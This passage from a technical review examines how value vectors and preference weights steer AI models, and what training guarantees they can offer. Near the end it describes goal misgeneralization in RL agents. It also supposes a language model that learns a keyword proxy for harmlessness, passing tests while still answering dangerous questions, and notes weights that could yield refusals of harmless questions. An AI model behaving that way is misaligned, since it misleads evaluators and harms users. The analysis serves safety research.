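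| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

The theory arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism, are near-universal. The circle makes the theory testable, because people who score high on one value should tend to score high on its neighbours and low on its opposites. A designer's own list of values usually gives no such prediction to test.

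The two main questionnaires for measuring these values are the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate values on a nine-point scale, and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for their profiles. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites evidence for the theory from 82 countries. Individuals differ a lot in how they rank the values, but most social groups rank them in a similar order on average. A value vector for an age group or a nationality therefore contains much less information about a person than that person's own answers would.

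Trained classifiers and language models can also score text for a value, but their scores can be unstable. *VALUEFLOW* had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, from −10 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). The highest and lowest ratings of the same text differed by 7.1 points on average, and in 48% of cases the sign differed between models. Paraphrasing the prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

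Scores were more stable when a model judged which of two texts supported the value more, instead of rating each text directly. A program then gave each text a strength θ, so that the probability of text 1 beating text 2 is σ(θ₁ − θ₂), the formula that reward models use for pairs of replies. This reduced the average range from 7.1 to 2.8 points and sign changes from 48% to 29%. The scores were also closer to human ratings, with an average deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for direct ratings by the four models tested.

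The program fits the scale separately for each value, so a score of 6 for security and a score of 6 for hedonism don't represent the same strength. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the scores in a weighted sum.

### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

Numbers can also be learned from people's choices, which involves two separate tasks. One is to learn a grounding, which specifies how far each outcome serves each value. The other is to learn a value system, which specifies how a person ranks outcomes when all the values count. In the wasp example, the scores (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8) are the grounding, and the weights (0.8, 0.2) represent one user's value system. Linear scalarisation combines the two. The user sets only the weights, so the meaning of the vector depends on a grounding the user may never see.

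Overall choices alone don't reveal both the weights and the scores. Someone who acts as if helpfulness counts twice as much as harmlessness might have weights of (2/3, 1/3). But weights of (1/2, 1/2) would lead to the same choices if the helpfulness scores were twice as large. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with inferring rewards from behaviour, since many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

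The study of societies deals with this by asking each simulated agent more questions. The agent compares two courses of action and reports which one serves each value better and which one it prefers overall. The answers about single values train the grounding, which all agents share, and the overall preferences train the weights. To group agents with similar preferences, the program alternates between putting each agent in the group whose weights best predict its choices and adjusting the weights and the grounding to fit the answers better. Meanwhile, it trains a policy conditioned on the weights and asks the agents about new behaviour from that policy.

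Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 28 simulated agents with 14 different value systems in the car problem. They compared their method with an earlier multi-objective method and with a version of their own method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The table shows how often each method agreed with the agents on comparisons it hadn't trained on.

| Method | Overall choice | Achievement | Safety | Comfort |
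|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 90.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 74.8% |
| Earlier method | 89.0% | 88.4% | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| Fixed comparisons only | 77.1% | 77.5% | 68.2% | 62.8% |

The new method predicted overall choices only slightly better than the earlier one, but its measure of safety was much more accurate. A system can therefore predict people's choices quite well while its number for "safety" is wrong about a quarter of the time, and checking a value vector only against overall choices would miss those errors.

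Good predictions also don't guarantee good behaviour. In the firefighter problem, the version with fixed comparisons predicted 91.5% of choices, but policies trained on its rewards had a hypervolume of 0, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards. The learned rewards worked for the kinds of behaviour in the comparisons but failed in situations that came up when policies were trained to maximise those rewards. With new questions during training, the hypervolume was about 39.

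The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mostly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is realistic in many fields, including medicine. But they built their simulated agents to share one grounding, so the results can't show whether real people agree that much or how badly the method would do if they didn't.

### Values as positions in a space

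Some systems represent values as positions in a space with many dimensions instead of as a short list of named numbers. Texts that express similar values should be close together in that space.

HIVES, the space in *VALUEFLOW*, combines Schwartz's theory, moral foundations theory (which includes values such as fairness) and lists of duties and rights. Each theory is a hierarchy in which broad values branch into narrower ones. A panel of seven language models sorts texts into the branches, and people decide the unresolved cases. Training then adjusts a general text-embedding model to move two texts closer together if they share a branch and both support or both oppose the value. A second stage connects the theories with 274 shared anchors, such as "helping others", so that related ideas from different theories are near each other.

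The individual coordinates in HIVES have no names. A text's meaning is read from its distance to other embeddings, so a text close to the embedding of "security" expresses something like security. HIVES matched the hierarchy better than both the model it started from and a competing value embedding, ranking similar and dissimilar texts over 20% better. This test shows that the training worked, but it can't show that the hierarchy is right, because the hierarchy also supplied the training labels.

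A more independent test used the space to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups from 5% of an opinion survey, and added them to prompts asking a model to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The gains were uneven. For Phi-4, accuracy on religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, while accuracy on groups defined by region, education or income fell. The profiles therefore contain some information about people's opinions, but not much.

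In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the competing embedding, UniVaR, without labelling any answer with a value. They wrote 4,296 questions based on 87 human values, paraphrased and translated them, and collected about a million answers from language models in 25 languages. They translated every answer into English to remove clues about the original language. Training then moved sets of answers closer together if they came from the same model in the same language, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese counted as separate sources of values.

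In the test, a simple classifier used UniVaR's embedding of a question and its answer to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced the answer. It was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 4.0% with the best ordinary text embedding. On questions that don't involve values, such as requests for computer code, accuracy fell to about 2.6%. Cahyawijaya and colleagues take the drop as evidence that UniVaR captures values and very little else.

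The drop makes translation errors a less likely explanation, since they would affect both kinds of question. But UniVaR was trained only on value questions, so it may have learned patterns that appear only in answers to them, such as how a model hedges or declines to take sides. Its coordinates are unnamed, and training never linked a direction to one of the 87 values, so although UniVaR can show that two models answer differently, a user couldn't use it to ask for more emphasis on security.

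Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, works backwards from an agent's decisions to the priorities that would justify them. Suppose a car computes a score for how likely it is that the object ahead is a pedestrian, and brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means braking for more pedestrians but also for more plastic bags. If the threshold is the best one for the designer's priorities, then

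cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss = (change in hit rate / change in false-alarm rate) × (share of pedestrians / share of other objects)

where both changes are for a tiny move of the threshold. For example, suppose that 1% of the objects are pedestrians, and that lowering the threshold slightly adds 1 percentage point to the hit rate and 5 to the false-alarm rate. The cost ratio is 1/5 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.002, so the car treats missing a pedestrian as about 500 times as bad as braking for a bag. Yamin and colleagues used similar reasoning when they worked out which cost ratio best explained a model's triage decisions.

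The two coordinates of the vector are the rates at which hits and false alarms change with the threshold. Neither measures a priority on its own, because doubling all the car's scores would halve both coordinates without changing when the car brakes. Only their ratio, combined with how common pedestrians are, gives the relative weight of misses and false alarms. For agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a speed, each coordinate is the rate at which a risk changes with the action.

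In a simulation with 20 agents, Bontempi recovered the cost ratios that had determined each agent's threshold. A second simulation compared ten speed policies for a 250-kilometre drive, and the vectors separated the aggressive policies from the careful ones. In each simulation, either the agents' behaviour fitted the method's assumptions or the true risks were known. But a real car might have a bad threshold because its engineers misjudged the risks, and their mistake would show up as a moral priority in the method's results.

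### Does a value profile change behaviour as the theory predicts?

If a model uses "power" in Schwartz's sense, asking it to value power should also move its answers about universalism, politics and giving to charity towards those of people who value power. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested this with seven models and over five million questions. Each prompt began with a description such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and a sentence explaining that value.

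On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, all seven models produced a circle of the ten values like the human one. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for how closely their maps matched the human map after rotation and resizing, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the rotation and resizing are chosen to give the best fit, even unrelated maps usually score above 0.

The researchers then compared how values related to answers on other questionnaires in models and in people. A correlation of 1 would mean that every value had the same pattern of links to behaviour in both. Averaged over the seven models, the correlation was 0.78 for a game about giving to charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for the choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for helping others. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 0.68.

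In one variation, which is close to giving a model a value vector, Yehudai and colleagues put a completed values questionnaire in the prompt instead of describing a value in words. The average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, at 0.68 against 0.66, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can work out a person's priorities from a list of ratings, but evidently not every capable model can.

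These results show that models have learned how people with certain values tend to answer questionnaires. But most of the "behaviour" is answers about behaviour, and a model could give the expected answers without responding any differently to ordinary requests.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change in survey answers carries over to judgements about real situations. They used a separate version of a model for each value, rather than a value vector as an input. They trained each version to rate descriptions of its target value at 1 out of 6 and to keep the model's usual ratings for the other nine values. On descriptions the models hadn't seen, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6.

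The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who had just got out of debt refused a friend a large loan. A model with a lower rating for security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value it involved and the verdict that a lower rating should make more likely. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found most of them reasonable.

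The table shows how far the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as 20.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
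| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Five of the seven values carried over in all three models, so survey numbers can affect more than survey answers. Conformity did not carry over in any of them. Nie and colleagues noticed that the descriptions of conformity were mostly about following rules and showing restraint, while those of the other values more often involved taking action. When they rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language, the shifts became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0 to 3.6.

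Rewriting other values in the language of restraint had the opposite effect. For universalism in Qwen3, the shift in verdicts went from 14.6 to −11.8, even though the value's name and the target rating of 1 stayed the same and the rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning. The name "universalism" therefore isn't enough to determine what a model learns from the number attached to it.

In text-based games that reward players for reaching goals, lowering the achievement value made all three models score fewer points. Lowering the power value had mixed effects, and Llama's measured power-seeking went up. The survey described power in terms of legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games recorded power-seeking and harm to others, so "power" meant rather different things in the two.

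### Unequal values and combinations

*VALUEFLOW* tested ten models and found that how far prompting shifted their replies depended on the value as well as the model. It prompted the models to express a value at one of four levels, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", and used a language model to compare the replies with texts of known strength. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security was already high in most models, so it mostly had room to fall. One step on the scale therefore produces a different amount of change for each value. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, was also one of the ten models and among the most steerable, so its own result should be read with some caution.

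Combining values gave less control. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, and asking for more of one than the other changed the balance as expected. Opposed values interfered with each other, so when the prompt asked a model to reject both conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other barely moved or rose slightly.

When a prompt set five values at levels 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value at level 2 dominated. Values with negative targets usually weakened without turning into opposition, and some values with positive targets weakened too. For example, a prompt asking for strong universalism and slightly more conformity could lower conformity.

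Schwartz's circle predicts some of this, since people who care a lot about one value tend to care less about its opposites. A model that imitates people should show the same pattern, so some apparent side effects in controllability tests could be correlations the theory predicts. But the more faithfully a model reproduces the human links between values, the harder it may be to set each value separately. This matters when a user asks for an unusual combination and doesn't want the most typical person who roughly fits it.

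### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, argue that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how models respond to users. They gave eight open models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They also measured the probability each model assigned to 520 possible replies to 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas. Earlier research had linked the replies to values by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking.

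The two questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the replies was only about 0.3. In the longer questionnaire, the value an item was about explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For replies it explained about 4%, the amount expected by chance.

Song and colleagues think that models answer questionnaires consistently partly because the wording reveals what each item measures. The models were good at identifying the value behind a questionnaire item but almost unable to identify the value behind a request and reply. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, the share of variation explained fell from 53% to 43%. That drop could be due to chance, but a similar test on a personality questionnaire showed a clear drop, from 49%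 to 24%.

They also asked models to play people of different ages, genders, education levels and political views. On the longer questionnaire, the models' values shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between those groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60. For replies, the average was −0.03, so there was no relationship. The models also exaggerated the differences in their questionnaire answers, which changed over three times as much as the real groups differ, relative to the spread of the models' usual scores. A model that has learned stereotypes about old people or conservatives would produce this result.

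Song and colleagues also checked whether the models might plausibly write the fixed replies, since the replies would otherwise be a poor test. They had the models write ten replies of their own to each request, and the most probable of the five fixed replies typically ranked fourth out of all fifteen, so a model could plausibly have written it. They also found that people's questionnaire scores predicted which of the replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and replies measure related things. The study tested demographic personas and not direct instructions to hold a value, so it doesn't refute the results of Yehudai and colleagues. But it does show that agreement on questionnaires can't be the only evidence that a model has taken on a value profile.

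Results can also depend on the prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, compares the evidence behind earlier tests, including one by Rozen and colleagues that found a human-like value structure in language models only with a particular prompting strategy. The finding therefore applies to the models only when they are prompted that way.

It is still reasonable to use a person's questionnaire scores as an input, because there are decades of evidence that the questionnaire describes people reasonably well. The objection applies to using the same questionnaire to check whether the model interprets those scores correctly. A better check is to have the model write replies and judge those, as in *VALUEFLOW*.

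### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. Bontempi's example is a medical agent that must consider both a patient's life and the cost of treatment. If the two have no common scale, a vector such as (0.9, 0.1) doesn't measure anything, even though it looks precise.

Bontempi replies that an agent acting under uncertainty makes the trade-off anyway. Any braking threshold implies an exchange rate between missed pedestrians and needless stops, even if nobody chose it, and it is better to know the rate. Bontempi adds that people who accept the agent's decisions implicitly accept its exchange rate. For example, if a car trained in the Arizona desert drives the same way in central Naples, a driver who accepts its style is putting a lower weight on human life than the designers did.

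The first part of the reply is convincing, because an implied rate is useful information about a machine even if no rate could be justified. The second part is weaker. The driver in Naples may not know how risky the car is, or may have no other car, so accepting a decision is poor evidence that someone agrees with the priorities behind it.

A weighted sum also can't represent everyone's priorities. Suppose three treatment plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for comfort and survival, and a patient prefers the balanced plan. If the weights sum to 1, that plan always scores 0.45 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so no weights lead to the patient's choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is a form of utilitarianism in which values are different sources of good that each person weighs. The framework doesn't fit someone who thinks a minimum level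 of safety is a right that shouldn't be traded for other values.

### When the meaning changes with the situation

The same value can require different actions in different situations. A grounding can handle this because it scores each action together with the situation, so locking a door can count as safe when a stranger is outside and dangerous during a fire.

Matching a number to the value it is named after is harder when the meaning of the value's name changes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt a definition of values as abstract concepts whose interpretation depends on context, so they learn a new grounding for each field from people who know it. Surveys could supply the same information, but they take a lot of expert work. A grounding for firefighters can't be reused for nurses, even if both groups care about "professionalism".

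*VALUEFLOW* takes the simpler option of using one scale per value for all topics, and lists context-sensitive representations as future work. This makes scores easy to compare across topics, but only if "security" means roughly the same thing in a question about savings as in one about border control. With a separate scale for each field, the numbers fit each field better but don't transfer between fields. For example, a weight of 0.6 on safety learned from someone's choices about cars wouldn't show how much risk that person would accept from a medicine, because the safety scores for cars and medicines would have different units.

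## What can a value vector guarantee about behaviour?

Giving a model a value vector guarantees nothing about its behaviour, because the model can learn to ignore it or respond to it in the wrong direction. A guarantee has to come from something else, such as evidence that training found nearly the best policy, a restriction built into the model, or a separate check on its outputs.

### Policies that are optimal for their weights

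A policy that maximises a weighted sum of its objectives is Pareto-optimal if every weight is above zero. If another policy did at least as well on every objective and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, so the first policy would not have maximised the sum.

The argument fails if a weight is zero. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of 0, reply A to the question about the wasps' nest, which scores (0.9, 0.2), ties with a reply that scores (0.9, 0.7). A policy that maximises the weighted sum may produce either, even though the second is just as helpful and much less harmful.

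A conditioned policy has to do well at many weights with a single set of parameters. Lee and colleagues prove a result for this case. Let V*(w) be the best weighted score that the model could reach at weights w if its parameters served only those weights. If one set of parameters θ satisfies

weighted score of θ at w ≥ V*(w) − ε, for every w at once,

then the policy is within ε of optimal at every w, and if ε is zero, it is Pareto-optimal wherever all the weights are positive. The condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the result is mainly useful for showing what training has to achieve.

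A small ε can allow a lot of waste on an objective with a low weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and harmlessness has a weight of 0.1. Another policy could be just as helpful and score up to 0.2 higher on harmlessness, because 0.1 × 0.2 is 0.02. At a weight of 0.01, ε would allow 2 points of waste, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1.

Engineers can measure part of ε by training separate models for some weights and comparing them with the conditioned policy. Lee and colleagues point out that the largest gap found this way is only a lower limit on ε, since the gap could be larger at untested weights. Part of ε comes from sharing one model between all the weights, and part comes from the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original language model during training. This penalty also affects models trained for a single weight.

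This result applies to scores averaged over prompts, so it doesn't cover individual replies. With an ε of 0.01, a policy could produce the best possible reply to 99% of prompts and score 1 point below the best on the other 1%.

Pareto-optimality also doesn't mean that a policy follows its weights. If A and B are the only good replies, a policy that always writes B is Pareto-optimal, whatever weights the user sets. The user needs the policy to be optimal for the weights it received, which is a stronger property.

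Most systems learn their reward models from people's choices, which adds another source of error. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the best policies for all weights cover a convex Pareto front, but the proof assumes a teacher who always reports the true preference between two stretches of behaviour. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) instead gives a bound that allows for errors in the learned rewards. The possible shortfall is smallest at equal weights and grows as the weights become more unequal, so the guarantee is weaker for users with strong priorities.

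### When a higher weight must give a better result

Optimal policies also respond to their weights in a predictable direction. Suppose outcome u is the best for weights w, and outcome u′ is the best for weights w′. Then w · u ≥ w · u′ and w′ · u′ ≥ w′ · u. Adding these gives

(w′ − w) · (u′ − u) ≥ 0

With two objectives, raising the helpfulness weight lowers the harmlessness weight by the same amount, so the change in helpfulness must be at least as large as the change in harmlessness, counting a decrease as negative. If helpfulness fell, harmlessness would fall too, and the new outcome would be worse on both, which is impossible for a Pareto-optimal policy. Helpfulness therefore rises or stays the same.

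With three objectives, even an optimal policy can deliver less of an objective when that objective's weight rises. Suppose the only possible outcomes are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). At weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) they score 0.35 and 0.32, so the first is better. At (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) they score 0.35 and 0.36, so the second is better. The first objective's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but its result falls from 0.5 to 0.4. This can't happen if the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other, so keeping that proportion fixed is a fairer way to test whether an agent follows a weight.

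The direction is much less certain when the policy is only nearly optimal. If the policy is within ε of the best at both settings, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes −2ε. With two objectives, ε = 0.02 and a weight change of 0.1, the policy could lose up to 0.4 in helpfulness relative to harmlessness even though the user asked for more helpfulness. Larger weight changes reduce this possible loss, which is at most 0.05 for a change of 0.8.

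### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose the wasp example has another possible reply, E, which explains the safe methods and mentions one risky method with a warning. E scores (0.68, 0.45), and B scores (0.5, 0.8). E is less harmful than A and more helpful than B, so neither dominates it. But no weights give E the highest weighted score, and the same was true of the balanced treatment plan.

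| Helpfulness weight | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.565 |
| 0.6 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.690 | 0.590 | 0.611 |

E scores 0.45 + 0.23w, where w is the helpfulness weight. It beats A only if w is below about 0.53 and B only if w is above about 0.66, so it never beats both. In a graph of the two scores, E lies just below the line between A and B, and a weighted sum never selects a point that lies below a line between two others.

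A policy that can choose at random can do better than E on average. Writing A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time gives average scores of (0.68, 0.53). Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums miss no points on the Pareto front if the model can mix its policies freely, but they regard that as an idealisation for a single model. A user who asks once also gets either A or B rather than the average, and may reasonably prefer a moderate reply to a 45% chance of a dangerous one.

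Other formulas can select E. Weighted Tchebycheff scalarisation multiplies each score's distance from an ideal score by that score's weight, then selects the reply whose largest result is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and weights of (0.6, 0.4), the largest results are 0.32 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.22 for E, so E wins. E also wins for any other helpfulness weight between about 0.52 and 0.71.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a smooth version of this formula, applied to average returns in environments with a finite number of states and actions. They prove that if all the weights are positive, each set of weights has exactly one best outcome, which is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal outcome is the best for some weights. Because policies in their setting can randomise, the Pareto front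 contains mixtures of A and B instead of E. The smooth formula moves through these mixtures as the weights change, whereas a weighted sum would jump from A to B at a weight of 0.6.

They also prove that, as long as every weight stays above some positive minimum, the outcome is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. This would rule out sudden reversals like the one between weights of 0.61 and 0.59 in the wasp example.

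The proofs cover exact solutions in finite environments, and Kubo and colleagues provide no theory for neural networks. They tested a neural version on eight tasks with discrete actions. Its average rank for hypervolume among six methods was 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear scalarisation. Its lead in expected utility was within the margin of error. The method also needs an ideal score for each objective, which engineers usually have to estimate from data.

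### Weights close to the ones used in training

A small change in the weights can't change the weighted score much, even if behaviour changes abruptly. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses this to derive a guarantee for weights that an agent hasn't trained on.

The reward for each step is φ · w, where φ is a list of features, such as the kind of object the agent has just picked up, and w gives the value of each feature. The agent trains a separate policy for each of several weight vectors and learns each policy's successor features ψ, which are the expected future totals of φ with later steps discounted. Given new weights, the agent can calculate the value of each old policy as ψ · w without retraining it. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies.

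Compared with the best policy for the new weights, the agent loses at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value, φ_max is the maximum length of φ, d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest trained ones, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of value.

The proof compares the new weights with the nearest trained ones:

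1. The reward for one step differs by φ · (w − w′). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of a dot product to the product of the two lengths, so the difference is at most φ_max × d.
2. Over the whole future, the difference is at most φ_max × d × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals φ_max × d / (1 − γ).
3. This difference can count twice. The best return under the new weights can be that much higher than the best return under the old ones, and the old policy can earn that much less when judged by the new weights.
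4. Choosing among all the old policies in each state does at least as well as following the nearest one, apart from a loss of up to 2ε / (1 − γ) due to estimation errors.

Barreto and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their navigation tests, which makes the first factor 40. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, so φ_max is √2, and the agent has trained on weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). New weights of (0.7, 0.3) are about 0.14 away from the nearest trained weights. With perfect estimates, the loss is at most 40 × 0.2 = 8, so the agent could lose up to 40% of the highest possible return, which is 20. An ε of 0.05 raises the limit by 2. For weights of (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 24 even with perfect estimates. This is more than the agent could earn, so the bound guarantees nothing.

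Training more policies makes the bound more useful. Limiting the loss to 1 point takes 40 evenly spaced policies, so that every helpfulness weight is within 0.0125 of a trained one. The number of policies needed grows rapidly with the number of objectives. In practice, agents can do much better than the bound. In a test with a simulated robotic arm, Barreto and colleagues trained an agent on only four of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other eight improved as well.

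The bound doesn't apply to a single network that takes the weights as input. The proof relies on having policies that are each optimal for their own weights and on comparing them explicitly, whereas a conditioned network may behave quite differently at weights between two it was trained on. The bound also limits only the loss in the weighted total. In the wasp example, moving the helpfulness weight from 0.61 to 0.59 barely changes the best total but raises harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.8.

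### Outputs that never fall as an input rises

Some restrictions hold however training turns out. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, build models whose output can't fall when a chosen input z rises and everything else stays the same:

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z), for every x, every z and every δ > 0

One experiment used facts about people as inputs rather than preference weights. Its models predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. An ordinary neural network sometimes predicted a lower chance of passing for students with better grades. Among students with a test score of 15, it gave those with a 2.7 grade average a better chance than those with a 3.5, probably because it had few examples in that range.

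The constrained model adds up one curve for each input. Each curve consists of straight segments between a fixed set of points, and training keeps each point at least as high as the one before it. The model was right on 94.97% of test cases, compared with 94.89% for both the neural network and the same model without constraints, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy. In a credit card experiment with 24 inputs, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.9%, which Wang and Gupta attribute to chance.

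Engineers could apply the same constraint to a value vector. For example, a model that scores how cautious to be could guarantee that the score never falls when the harmlessness weight rises. Unlike the results about optimal policies, this guarantee would hold for every input, including kinds absent from training. But a model whose score doesn't depend on the weight at all also satisfies the constraint. Requiring the score to rise would exclude that model but still allow a negligible rise.

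To control which option a model chooses, a constraint has to apply to the difference between the options' scores, not to each score separately. If the scores for "answer" and "refuse" both rise with the harmlessness weight, the score for "answer" may rise faster and overtake the other.

The constraint compares cases that differ in only one input, but when preference weights sum to one, raising one always lowers another. With two objectives, engineers can treat the pair of weights as a single number. With three or more, they have to either drop the requirement that the weights sum to one or specify how the other weights should change. This kind of constraint can't apply to a language model that receives preference weights as words, because the model has no numerical input to constrain.

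Even a perfectly monotonic output can have the wrong consequences, for example if a higher harmlessness weight only produces more refusals of harmless questions. Wang and Gupta discuss a similar gap between decisions about individual cases and results for whole groups. Suppose a funding model favours poorer schools in each of two states:

| | Poorer schools funded | Richer schools funded |
|---|---|---|
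| State 1 | 80% | 70% |
| State 2 | 30% | 20% |

If 90% of the richer schools and 10% of the poorer ones are in state 1, the model funds 65% of richer schools overall and 35% of poorer ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta prove that the constraint limits the imbalance, but in this example their bound only guarantees that the rate for richer schools is at most nine times the rate for poorer ones. In their experiment on real funding proposals, the constraint reduced the largest such imbalance from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points with 28 inputs.

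### Imitating actions that led to an outcome

SteerLM learns to imitate past replies labelled with their scores, and some agents learn the same way from past actions labelled with the outcomes that followed. This kind of training can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect model.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a small counterexample. An agent has two actions and receives a command to reach one of two states. Each action leads to its own state with probability α and to the other state otherwise. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command and succeeds with probability α.

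Suppose α is 0.6, both commands are equally common, and the agent starts with the best policy, so it takes each action half of the time. Among the attempts that end in state 1, 60% used action 1 and 40% used action 2 and got there by luck. The agent learns to imitate both, so when the command is to reach state 1, it takes action 1 only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, barely better than choosing at random. Further rounds don't help, because the agent still takes each action half of the time overall and so collects the same mix of data.

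Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the failure by dividing training into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all commands, and the second makes actions more likely if they tend to produce the commanded outcome. The second step always helps, but the first can undo what the agent had learned about responding to commands. In their example with two tasks, one round of training lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that in some environments performance falls in every round. They fix this by estimating the average behaviour and dividing it out, which guarantees improvement under certain assumptions. If only one outcome matters, collecting new data with that command alone is enough.

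The agent's performance depends heavily on how random the environment is. If α is 0.99 in the example, the trained agent succeeds about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the best policy. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that these methods come close to optimal behaviour in finite environments that are close enough to deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can abruptly change how often the agent reaches its goals.

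SteerLM and similar language models face less of this risk. A reward model usually gives the same reply the same score each time, so luck has little effect on the score. Luck matters more if the target is something like whether a user follows the advice, which depends on much more than the reply.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

A model can follow the right goal throughout training and a different one afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment but using them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran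 to the end.

The reward was correct, and the agent did well on it, but reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was offered a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, but this fix requires someone to notice the proxy beforehand. In a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

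These agents had no value vector, but the same thing could happen with one. Suppose every dangerous question in the training data contains an obvious word such as "poison" or "bomb". A model could learn that a high harmlessness weight means refusing questions with those words, which would earn full reward during training. It would pass tests on similar questions at every weight. A user who set the weight to its maximum would still get a complete answer to a dangerous question phrased in ordinary words. The results about optimal policies don't rule this out, because they concern average scores on the prompts used to calculate those averages.

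### Low weights and untested settings

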